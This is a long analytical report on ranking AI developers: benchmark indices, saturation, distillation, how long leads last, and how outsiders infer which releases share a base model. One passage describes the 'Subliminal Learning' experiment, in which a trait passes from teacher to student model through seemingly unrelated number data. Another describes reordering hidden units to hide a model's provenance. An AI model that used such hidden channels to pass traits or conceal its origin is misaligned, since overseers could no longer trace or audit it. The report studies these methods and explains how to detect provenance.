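Indices have some of the same problem because they include scores reported by developers. In Zhu's data, 26% of the scores came from developers, 34% from outside leaderboards and 23% from Epoch's own tests, while the rest had no clear source. The developers' share rises to 40% on the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results, and reduces the effect by running its own tests and collecting scores from leaderboards that publish every result. These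 measures work best for models that outsiders have had time to test, since most of the scores available in the first days after a release come from the developer.

A developer can also calculate an index privately, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's jump in capability, warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks. Its in-house ECI score would then be higher than Epoch's, even though both use the same method.

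Saturation leaves fewer benchmark results that are useful for ranking developers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have nearly reached its ceiling, so that a few faulty questions or lucky answers decide their order. Amin found the top five coding models within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while their scores on GPQA Diamond were spread over 9.1 points. The coding test could no longer rank those five, although people could still cite its scores to name a winner.

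Transcripts may contain information that the scores no longer capture. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers took questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and kept only the new models' correct answers. Another language model then compared the answers in pairs and judged which came from the more capable system. The researchers used these judgements to predict how each new model would do on harder questions.

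The method's squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. But when the researchers tested the method in science and maths for each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026, it was no more accurate than that assumption in four of the ten cases, and it underestimated the first reasoning models. It also worked worse in coding, cybersecurity and science when the judge could not see the models' reasoning, which closed developers often withhold. Harder tests are probably still a better way to rank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

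### The dimension that one number hides

An index that gives each model a single score assumes that better models are better at nearly everything. This is largely true, and a model that does well in maths usually does well in coding too. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

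Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum gave every listed benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation, so it is a reasonable measure of general capability.

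The next one gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and running a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. The pattern was only slightly stronger than those that appear in random data of the same shape, and the analysis had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Later data support it better. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's general ECI with separate versions for software engineering and maths. The advantage in software engineering has appeared in most generations and persists in recent models. The weakness in maths may be fading, since the maths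 scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

With a second dimension, the mix of tests can decide a close ranking. Suppose Alder's model scores 163 on coding tests and 157 on maths tests, while Birch's scores 161 on both. An index that weights the subjects equally puts Birch ahead by 161 to 160. The two tie if coding gets two thirds of the weight, and Alder leads by half a point if it gets three quarters. Adding more tests in the same proportions would shrink the error intervals but would not help determine which proportions are right.

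Differences of this kind are not always consistent across a developer's models. Amin measured how far each model's science score was from the score predicted by its coding performance. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the prediction and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 below. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below, while Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was about 3.5 above. The predictions for individual models had a margin of 16 points either way, and developers supplied most of the scores. Amin's explanations, which borrow from the physics of phase transitions, go well beyond this evidence. The spread among Anthropic's models is a good reason not to infer a company's strengths from one release.

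How the second dimension bears on a developer's underlying standing depends on why models improve at many things together. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. One deep ability may raise performance everywhere, in which case a lead in coding should spread to other subjects. Or developers may be investing in each subject separately, in which case a lead in coding mainly shows where a company has invested, and a rival could close the gap by investing more there. The Claude pattern is mild evidence for the second explanation. The distinction hardly matters for a developer that leads in every subject by several months, but when two companies are a point apart, there may be no single answer to which is ahead.

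### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

An evaluator can keep its questions secret so that developers cannot train on them or choose which results to publish. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and a growing set of benchmarks. In the simulation, moving from public to secret tests brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. A secret test can still reward the wrong skills. The simulation's designers set many of its assumptions by hand and offer it as a source of hypotheses, so it does not show how large either effect is in the real market.

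Governments have tested models with private questions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. CAISI had built the private ones with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

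CAISI's department has an interest in American models doing well, but public data also showed that DeepSeek V3.1 was well behind. In its December 2025 table, Epoch AI gave V3.1 a score of 138.5 and GPT-5, one of the American models in CAISI's comparison, a score of 150. At a rate of 15 points a year, that gap is about nine months.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Epoch estimated six to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity, and four months on its general index, or six under a stricter rule for ties. The estimates may cover different models and dates, so the agreement is only rough. Still, if public scores made trailing developers look a year closer than they were, a government test should have shown a much longer lag. A distortion of two or three months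 could easily go undetected in ranges this wide.

### Distillation from a rival

Training on a stronger model's answers could raise a follower's public benchmark scores more than its wider ability. The follower chooses which questions to ask, and is likely to favour coding, maths and other subjects that benchmarks cover. The stronger model may also have been trained on some benchmark questions, and its answers would pass them on. But worked solutions teach methods as well as answers, and a model that learns a general method can use it on problems that no benchmark contains.

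Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style and had closed little of the gap on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. This is direct evidence that imitation can make a model seem closer to a rival than it is, but the models had at most 13 billion parameters and learned from ordinary chat answers. A large developer today starts from a far stronger base model and can add its own reinforcement learning.

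The American companies say that the practice is widespread. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. DeepSeek had said in *Nature* in September 2025 that its pretraining data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such answers deliberately. It did not discuss Claude there.

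Even if the accusations are accurate, the number of exchanges does not show how much they helped. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they would total 750 million tokens, about 1/20,000 of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. But post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and a small set of good solutions can matter a great deal at that stage.

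A follower's score might fall more than a leader's on private questions because of distillation, leaked questions or tuning to benchmarks, and public data cannot separate these causes. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to benchmarks, so the index may understate how far behind they are. To isolate distillation, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model, one on a rival's answers and one on equally good material from elsewhere, and compare them on public and private tests. No one has published such a comparison for a current leading model, and there is no accepted estimate of how many points or months a developer gains from distillation.

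How a follower made its gains matters most for judging its underlying standing. A follower that has learned the methods will keep most of its gains if a rival blocks its access, but one that depends on the rival's answers can fall back even if its public model is strong.

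## What past sequences of releases show about leads and catching up

Epoch AI found that 17 models in turn took first place on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Companies have held first place for longer than their individual models have, because a leader often replaces its own best model before a rival can beat it.

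### First place by company

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, 12 of the 17 leaders since GPT-4 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. First place passed from one company to another only nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" and took this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but that count includes times when a developer overtook its own model and so lost nothing to a rival.

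After GPT-4's year in first place, OpenAI led four more times, for 72, 200, 216 and 180 days. Its rivals' completed leads lasted 40, 84, 16 and 23 days, and Anthropic was 84 days into another when the table ended on 1 September 2026. From February 2024 to that date, OpenAI was first on 73% of days, Anthropic on 23% and Google on 4%.

Nine of the 17 new leaders beat the old one by less than two points, a margin small enough for measurement error to explain. For example, ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that the latest leader, Claude Fable 5, was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. It was 0.3 points behind in Epoch AI's next set of scores and 0.8 points ahead in the September table.

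Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that some leads would last longer under a stricter rule. If a new leader has to beat the old one by at least two points, only nine of the 17 changes remain, and only two of those are between companies. Under that rule, OpenAI led from March 2023 to September 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first. The rule favours whichever company reaches a score first, so it misses some real leads by rivals. The true number of changes between companies is probably between two and nine.

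### Staggered releases and cadence

Staggered release dates alone can make equally able developers take turns in the lead, as Alder and Birch did. Suppose three such developers take turns releasing models, with one release every two months. If scores rise along a trend of 15 points a year, each new model scores 2.5 points more than the last and takes first place. The lead then passes to a different company every two months, which is not far from the seven weeks that Epoch found for models.

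Real releases also vary in quality. If this variation has a standard deviation of two points, a new model beats the one before it about 81% of the time, so some leads last longer than two months. On average, each of the three developers still leads a third of the time. More generally, equally able developers should each lead for a share of the time roughly equal to their share of releases, so a company that releases more often will lead more of the time.

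The September table lets us check whether frequent releases explain OpenAI's record. The counts below cover January 2025 to August 2026 and include only releases that raised a developer's own best score. The longest wait may have begun in 2024 or still been going on at the end of the period.

| Developer | Releases that raised its best score | Of these, took first place | Longest wait for an improvement (months) | Points behind the leader, 1 September 2025 | Points behind the leader, 1 September 2026 |
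|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 8 | 4.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 2 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| SpaceXAI | 6 | 0 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 0 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 0 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 0 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 | 12.1 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Meta's two Llama 4 models came out a day apart and count once. Moonshot's total includes Kimi K2, its first model in the table.

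Anthropic improved its best score more often than OpenAI did. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been equally able, then given how many releases each made, OpenAI would have led about 35% of the time, Anthropic 39% and Google 26%. The actual figures for those 20 months were 80%, 14% and 6%. Staggered releases can therefore explain why the lead changed so often, but not why it kept returning to OpenAI. OpenAI's expensive Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer, don't explain it either, because leaving them out doesn't change which company led on any day of the period.

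A regular release schedule also doesn't guarantee a high position. Moonshot never went more than four months without an improvement but ended five points behind. OpenAI was less than a point behind on 1 September 2026, even though it had gone more than four months without an improvement.

### One developer's series of models

Developers like to compare a new model with their own previous one. This measures their own progress but not that of rivals, who may have gained as much or more. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four successive OpenAI models on 615 questions from business school cases. Another language model marked the answers against checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions and gave partial credit.

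| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 88.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88.0% |

OpenAI gained 23 points in about two years, but that alone does not show that it was pulling ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals of those two scores overlap, so they are best treated as tied. Google's entry is a Flash model, so its score is little evidence of how well the company's best model would do.

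The series is also an unreliable guide to OpenAI's speed. The gains between its successive models shrink from 16.8 points to 4.2 and then 2.3, which would suggest that progress had nearly stopped. On the ECI, however, the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was 12.5 points, up from about ten for the step before. The two measures differ even more for Anthropic, whose Fable 5 is ten ECI points above Sonnet 4.6 but no better on the business cases. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's emphasis on software engineering may be the reason. The best models may also be nearing the test's maximum score, at least under partial credit. When an answer had to meet every item on the checklist, they succeeded only about half the time.

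### Whether developers catch up where they are behind

The largest study of catching up, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The study covers the ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories including coding, maths and creative writing.

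For the main analysis they looked at moments when a developer's top-rated model changed. Twelve developers had at least four such changes with enough data, which gave 106 changes and, with eight categories each, 848 observations. Before each change, the researchers measured how far the old model was behind the best rival in each category. They then fitted

improvement = usual gain for that developer and category + usual gain for that category and quarter + β × gap + error.

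The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. Suppose Alder is 40 points behind the best rival in coding and Birch is 30 behind, and the two are otherwise alike. Alder's next model should gain 4.8 points more than Birch's, which removes about half of the ten-point difference between them. Alder won't necessarily close half of its 40-point gap, because the rival may improve in the meantime.

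The first term in the formula limits the result further because it absorbs whatever is constant about a developer in a category. β therefore measures what happens when a developer is further behind than usual. A company that has always been 40 points behind in coding could stay there indefinitely without contradicting the 0.48.

Chance could produce a positive β without any catching up. If an old model's rating happens to be ten points too low, its gap and the improvement to the next model both look ten points too large. This is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. One way Raman and colleagues dealt with this was to subtract the effect expected from the published error of each rating, which lowered β only from 0.487 to 0.480.

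Second, they randomly split 116,257 votes from April to July 2025 in half and calculated separate ratings from each half. The models were identical in both halves, so any apparent improvement from one to the other was due to chance. When they repeated the regression on these ratings, the average slope over 20 splits was 0.10. Noise in the votes therefore explains only a small part of the result, although these votes covered just three of the eight categories.

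The split test does not rule out a second kind of regression to the mean. The old model may really have been unusually weak, perhaps because of a bad training run, and the next one may be normal for the developer. The improvement is then real, but the developer is returning to its usual position and may not be gaining on anyone in the long run.

The estimate is also subject to what economists call Nickell bias. The formula compares each release with the developer's own average, and with only about nine releases per developer, each one strongly influences that average. A low release then tends to be followed by a rise towards the average even if ratings move at random. The standard formula for this bias gives a β of about 0.3 for purely random movement over nine releases, so the true amount of catching up is probably well below 0.48.

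When the researchers separated the gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength, only the weakness predicted how much the next model improved. A model rated ten points lower than usual was followed by one rated only 3.6 points lower. This makes it less likely that developers were responding to particular competitors. When the researchers compared categories within the same release, β rose to 0.95, so developers improved most in their own weakest subjects. Even so, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed in every quarter above or below the level that the developer's overall strength would predict.

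### Crowding near the top

Raman and colleagues also measured the leader's margin over lower-ranked models in each category and averaged it across categories. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. One developer can hold several of these ranks, and a longer list brings the 10th model closer to the top even if the gaps between developers stay the same. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding does not come only from one or two companies releasing more models.

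The ECI shows a weaker version of the same trend. In Epoch's September table, the leader's margin over the 10th model fell by 28% over the same period, from 7.4 points to 5.4, but its margin over the fifth-ranked developer rose from 5.4 points to 6.1. Arena voters may have more trouble than in 2024 telling strong models apart in ordinary conversation, while the harder tests in the ECI still separate them.

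Neither result shows what causes catching up. Raman and colleagues propose diminishing returns as one mechanism, because a developer with a weak coding model can gain more from the same investment than one with a strong model. They also note that competition and model development change together, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Published methods, staff moving between companies and distillation from a leading model's answers could all produce the same pattern.

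### Standing a year later

Epoch's September table shows that, for 54% of the days from the end of February 2024 to 1 September 2025, the company in first place was also in first place a year later.

OpenAI led on all of those days. When OpenAI was ahead, it was also ahead a year later 72% of the time. When Anthropic or Google was ahead, neither was ahead a year later, and OpenAI led on 94% of those later days. Knowing which company had usually led was more useful for predicting the leader a year later than knowing which led on the day. But these figures come from a handful of long spells in first place, and they depend on how near-ties are decided. If GPT-5.5 Pro was really better than Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, the 72% becomes 93%.

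Developers stay near the front longer than they stay first. Between March 2023 and September 2026, OpenAI was never more than three points behind the leader, or a little over two months of progress at the recent pace. The five developers within six points of the top in September 2025 were all within 6.5 points a year later. Over that year, however, Anthropic rose from fifth to first and SpaceXAI fell from second to sixth.

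Large deficits were less stable. Meta was 17 points behind in September 2025 and seven behind a year later, while Mistral went from 15 behind to 20. A developer's next position is harder to predict after a long period without a release, like Meta's before Muse Spark, because the developer may return closer to the leader or further behind.

Among the top developers, a lead of one or two points has typically lasted for weeks, until another company releases a model. OpenAI's advantage as a company lasted much longer. Rivals interrupted it several times from 2024 onwards, but by September 2026 no interruption had lasted three months. That advantage may now be ending. Anthropic held or shared first place for much of the summer and autumn of 2026, and by late November the two companies were level on the ECI. A forecaster who relied only on OpenAI's record since 2023 would probably overestimate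 its position in 2027.

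## How outsiders tell which releases share a base model

Two releases share a base model if the developer made both by further training the same pretrained network. The leading American companies seldom explain how their models are related, so outsiders have to infer this from company statements, experiments on the models, and indirect clues such as price.

Whether two releases share a base model can depend on whether mid-training counts as pretraining. In mid-training, a developer trains an old base model further on newer text before post-training begins. The network stays the same size and starts from its old parameters, but it learns more recent facts. Some analysts would call the result a new base model, while others would call it an updated version of the old one because the developer has not done a second full pretraining run.

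### What developers state

For a closed model, the developer's own statement is the best evidence, if its wording covers the question. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the training data for the general-purpose models they sell in Europe. The form for this summary, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), has an entry for "model dependencies", but that entry covers only modifications of models "already placed on the Union market".

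Suppose Alder pretrains a base model, never releases it, and post-trains two copies that it sells in March and September. The two models share a base, but Alder could still truthfully report no dependencies, because the September model does not modify the March model and the base was never on sale.

OpenAI's 2026 *Public Summary of Training Content* documents for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each state that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Google had already used the same phrase for Gemini 3 Pro. "A prior model" would normally include an unreleased one, so the wording goes further than the form requires. But because two rivals used identical words, the phrase is probably standard legal wording, and whoever filled in the form may have been thinking only of released models. The statements make a new base model likely but don't prove it.

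In its EU summary for a whole family of models, Google says that each later member "is based on Gemini 3 Pro", including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this probably means a shared base. But a smaller network can't be the same network with more training, so for the Flash and Flash-Lite models, "based on" may mean that Google distilled Gemini 3 Pro into a new network. The phrase is therefore weaker evidence of a shared base than it looks, though it is stronger when both models are of the same type, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

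The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for issuing one document for models it trained in significantly different ways. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 but no Gemini 4 model. The main public clue to Gemini 4 Argon's base is still the Google spokesperson's remark that it is larger than earlier Pro models, which would rule out simple post-training of Gemini 3 Pro.

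Anthropic discloses less about which base model each release is built on. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies. The *System Card* (2026) for the same model calls it "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8", which fits either a new base model or an old one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is much clearer, describing them as "two configurations" of one model.

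Statements can also come too late to help a forecaster. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) complained that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 had a meaningful summary. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the EU could start enforcing the rule.

### Comparing the parameters of open models

If two models are open-weight, anyone can compare their parameters. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two separately trained networks have unrelated values in corresponding places, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's parameters closely match those of the model it came from.

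A company that wants to hide where its model came from can defeat the simplest comparison. Part of a network computes W₂g(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and g acts separately on each of the hidden units in between. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation P gives

(W₂Pᵀ) g(PW₁x) = W₂g(W₁x).

The model gives exactly the same answers, but its parameters are now in different places and no longer line up with the original's.

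*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to test whether two models are related. The test reorders one model's hidden units at random many times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. If the two models come from separate random starts, the original order should be no more similar than the shuffled ones, and it has only a one in 100 chance of beating all of 99 shuffles. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models.

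The researchers also devised a second test that matches up the hidden units first, so it still works if someone has reordered them. It does not give an exact probability of error, but it can locate the parts that models share. They used the test to trace how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make the starting point for Llama 3.2-3B.

Comparisons that use only summary statistics of models' parameters can cause disputes. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI compared such statistics for the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built its model on Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. Summary statistics discard most of the information in the individual parameters, and similar designs or training settings might produce similar patterns without any copying.

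### Testing closed models through their outputs

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's parameters, but they can compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same prompts to a model and its suspected parent and counted how often both chose the same next token. They also counted how often the model agreed with unrelated models. If its agreement with the suspected parent was significantly higher, they concluded that one model derived from the other.

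The researchers tried this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. A positive result is more trustworthy when the relationship was already plausible. For example, a test might detect 85% of related pairs and wrongly flag 7% of unrelated ones. Its positive results would be correct 92% of the time if half the pairs tested were related, but only 57% of the time if one in ten were.

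These error rates may not hold for the leading commercial models. The largest model in the study had four billion parameters, and heavy reinforcement learning could make two models with the same base behave quite differently. Models with different bases could also be mistaken for relatives, because developers train new models on text written by older ones. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to write some of the training data for GPT-5.5, and used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the data for GPT-6 Astra. These models probably share some habits even if their bases differ.

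A more specific sign of shared origin came from an experiment on how traits pass between models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

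The numbers have no connection to owls in meaning. The researchers proved that a trait can nevertheless pass through unrelated data if teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose a small amount of training gives the teacher its trait by moving its parameters by d. On some input, its output changes by approximately Jd, where the matrix J gives the effect of each parameter on the output. A student that still has the starting parameters takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's output. It moves by

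s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

d · s = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student partly in the direction of the trait, or at worst leaves the trait alone. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the overlap could be positive or negative. The argument assumes that the teacher got its trait through training, so it explains the owl experiment, in which the teacher got it from an instruction, only loosely.

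When Cloud and colleagues paired different models, the animal preferences did not reliably pass between them, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each picked up preferences from numbers the other generated. This fits a 2025 podcast interview in which Michelle Pokrass, who worked on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, said that the full-size GPT-4.1 was a mid-train, or "a freshness update", while the mini and nano versions were new pretraining runs. She did not name the older model that the full-size version was built on, but the experiment makes GPT-4o's base the obvious candidate.

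Nobody has measured how often the experiment is wrong about whether two models share a base. A negative result would be weak evidence that they don't, because in the open model Qwen2.5-7B the effect appeared for only some animals even when teacher and student were the same model. Outsiders can run the experiment only on models they can fine-tune, and companies often don't allow fine-tuning of their newest flagships.

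### Tokenizers, knowledge cutoffs, price and speed

A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a good sign of a new base model. A base model learns separate parameters for each token in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so a developer that switches tokenizers has to replace and retrain those parameters, which it would rarely do just to post-train an old base. Outsiders can often spot a switch from the number of tokens the company bills for a fixed piece of text. An unchanged tokenizer is much weaker evidence of a shared base. OpenAI kept the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, although GPT-4.5 was a far larger network than GPT-4o.

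A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model knows little about the world. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used cutoffs to guess how OpenAI's models are related. It argued that a reasoning model is very unlikely to come from a base model with a different cutoff, because post-training probably can't change the cutoff. Mid-training can change it, however. OpenAI lists a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o and June 2024 for GPT-4.1, so the group counted them as two bases. It acknowledged that OpenAI might update an old base with new data, and said it would regard the result as effectively a new base.

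The dates in the EU summaries can mislead as well.

| Model | Placed on the EU market | End of web crawling | Latest training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | May 2026 | 6 August 2026 |

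OpenAI was still collecting data for Astra 28 days before its release, and Anthropic was collecting data for Opus 5 in the month it came out. Neither company could have pretrained, post-trained and tested a flagship model in that time, so the latest data must have gone into later stages of training. Google gives its knowledge cutoff in both places, so its dates aren't directly comparable with the others'.

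Two models can also have similar data cutoffs but different bases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives a cutoff of 16 February 2026, the same month as GPT-5.5's latest data. But OpenAI places Luna at roughly the level of its earlier nano models, so it is almost certainly a much smaller network than GPT-5.5. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) classes it as a new model rather than a fine-tune. Asking a model about its own origins is even less reliable. Responses from DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

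Price is a clue to a network's size. To produce each token, a chip has to read the parameters in use from memory, so larger networks cost more to run. A large difference in price suggests two different networks, but converting the price into a size takes a lot of guesswork. GPT-4.5 cost about 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, but the AI Futures Project estimated that GPT-4.5 was only about five times as large. The group reasoned that large models are disproportionately expensive to run, and that OpenAI may have added a bigger markup to discourage use. Prices can also change while the network stays the same, as when OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% in June 2025.

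Speed is the weakest of these clues because it depends so much on chips and software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 takes as long per token as GPT-5.4, although OpenAI charges more for it. OpenAI attributes the matching speed to redesigning the whole system around newer Nvidia chips, and says that one change in how it divided up the work raised token speed by over 20%. Someone who looked only at speed might conclude that the two networks were the same size.

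### OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that every OpenAI flagship between those two, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, used an older base. The article gives no source for this. But some independent analysts guessed from prices and chips that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were already larger than GPT-5, which would require at least one new base between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

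The links in OpenAI's line have very different levels of support.

| Proposed link | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 uses an older pretrained network | Stated | Pokrass's interview |
| That network is GPT-4o's | Guessed | Subliminal learning between the two models |
| o1 and the o3 shown in December 2024 use GPT-4o's base | Guessed | AI Futures Project, from cutoffs and prices |
| The o3 released in April 2025 uses GPT-4.1's base | Guessed | AI Futures Project, from cutoffs and prices |
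| GPT-4.5 is a larger, separate network | Stated | OpenAI introduced it as its largest chat model |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 use the base of o3 or GPT-4o | Guessed | Similar prices, and similar scores without reasoning |
| GPT-5.2 has a new base | Stated, if the wording covers unreleased bases | OpenAI's EU summary |
| GPT-5.4 shares GPT-5.2's base | Guessed | Same cutoff and a similar price |
| GPT-5.5 has a new base | Reported, and stated with the same caveat | The Next Web and OpenAI's EU summary |

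If the guesses up to GPT-5.1 are all correct, OpenAI built most of its leading models on one pretraining run for about a year and a half. But it is much less likely that all the guesses are correct than that any one of them is. If three independent guesses each have a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 34%.

OpenAI's launch material doesn't settle the conflict over GPT-5.2. The company's announcement of GPT-5.5 covers its speed, price and hardware but doesn't present it as the first retrained base since GPT-4.5. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) describes the training data in general terms that it also uses for its other models. The EU summary for GPT-5.2 is more informative. If GPT-5.2 is not a modification of any earlier model, The Next Web's headline is wrong.

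The press report and OpenAI's answer on the EU form could both be true if OpenAI mid-trained an old, unreleased base for GPT-5.2 and interpreted the form narrowly. Mid-training would explain why the knowledge cutoff moved from September 2024 for GPT-5 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2. It would not explain an increase in size, but the evidence for that is mostly a price rise from $10 to $14 per million output tokens, which could have other causes. Still, a formal answer that OpenAI had a legal duty to give deserves more weight than an unsourced line in the press, so GPT-5.2 more likely than not had a new base. The case for a new base is stronger for GPT-5.5, because the press report and OpenAI's summary agree. OpenAI also says that it designed GPT-5.5 for newer Nvidia systems, and that it trained the model and now runs it on them.

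Another hint is which models have their own published summaries. AIAL found separate summaries for GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, but none for the full-size GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". One explanation is that GPT-5.4 shares GPT-5.2's base and Sol shares GPT-5.5's, while the small models came from their own pretraining runs, as Pokrass said GPT-4.1 nano did.

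AIAL raised the different possibility that Luna is the base for Sol. This is unlikely if Luna is the smaller network, as its place in the range suggests. The hint about Sol is also weak, because OpenAI doesn't define a model's lifecycle. AIAL lists Sol's summary as missing, so OpenAI may simply not have published one.

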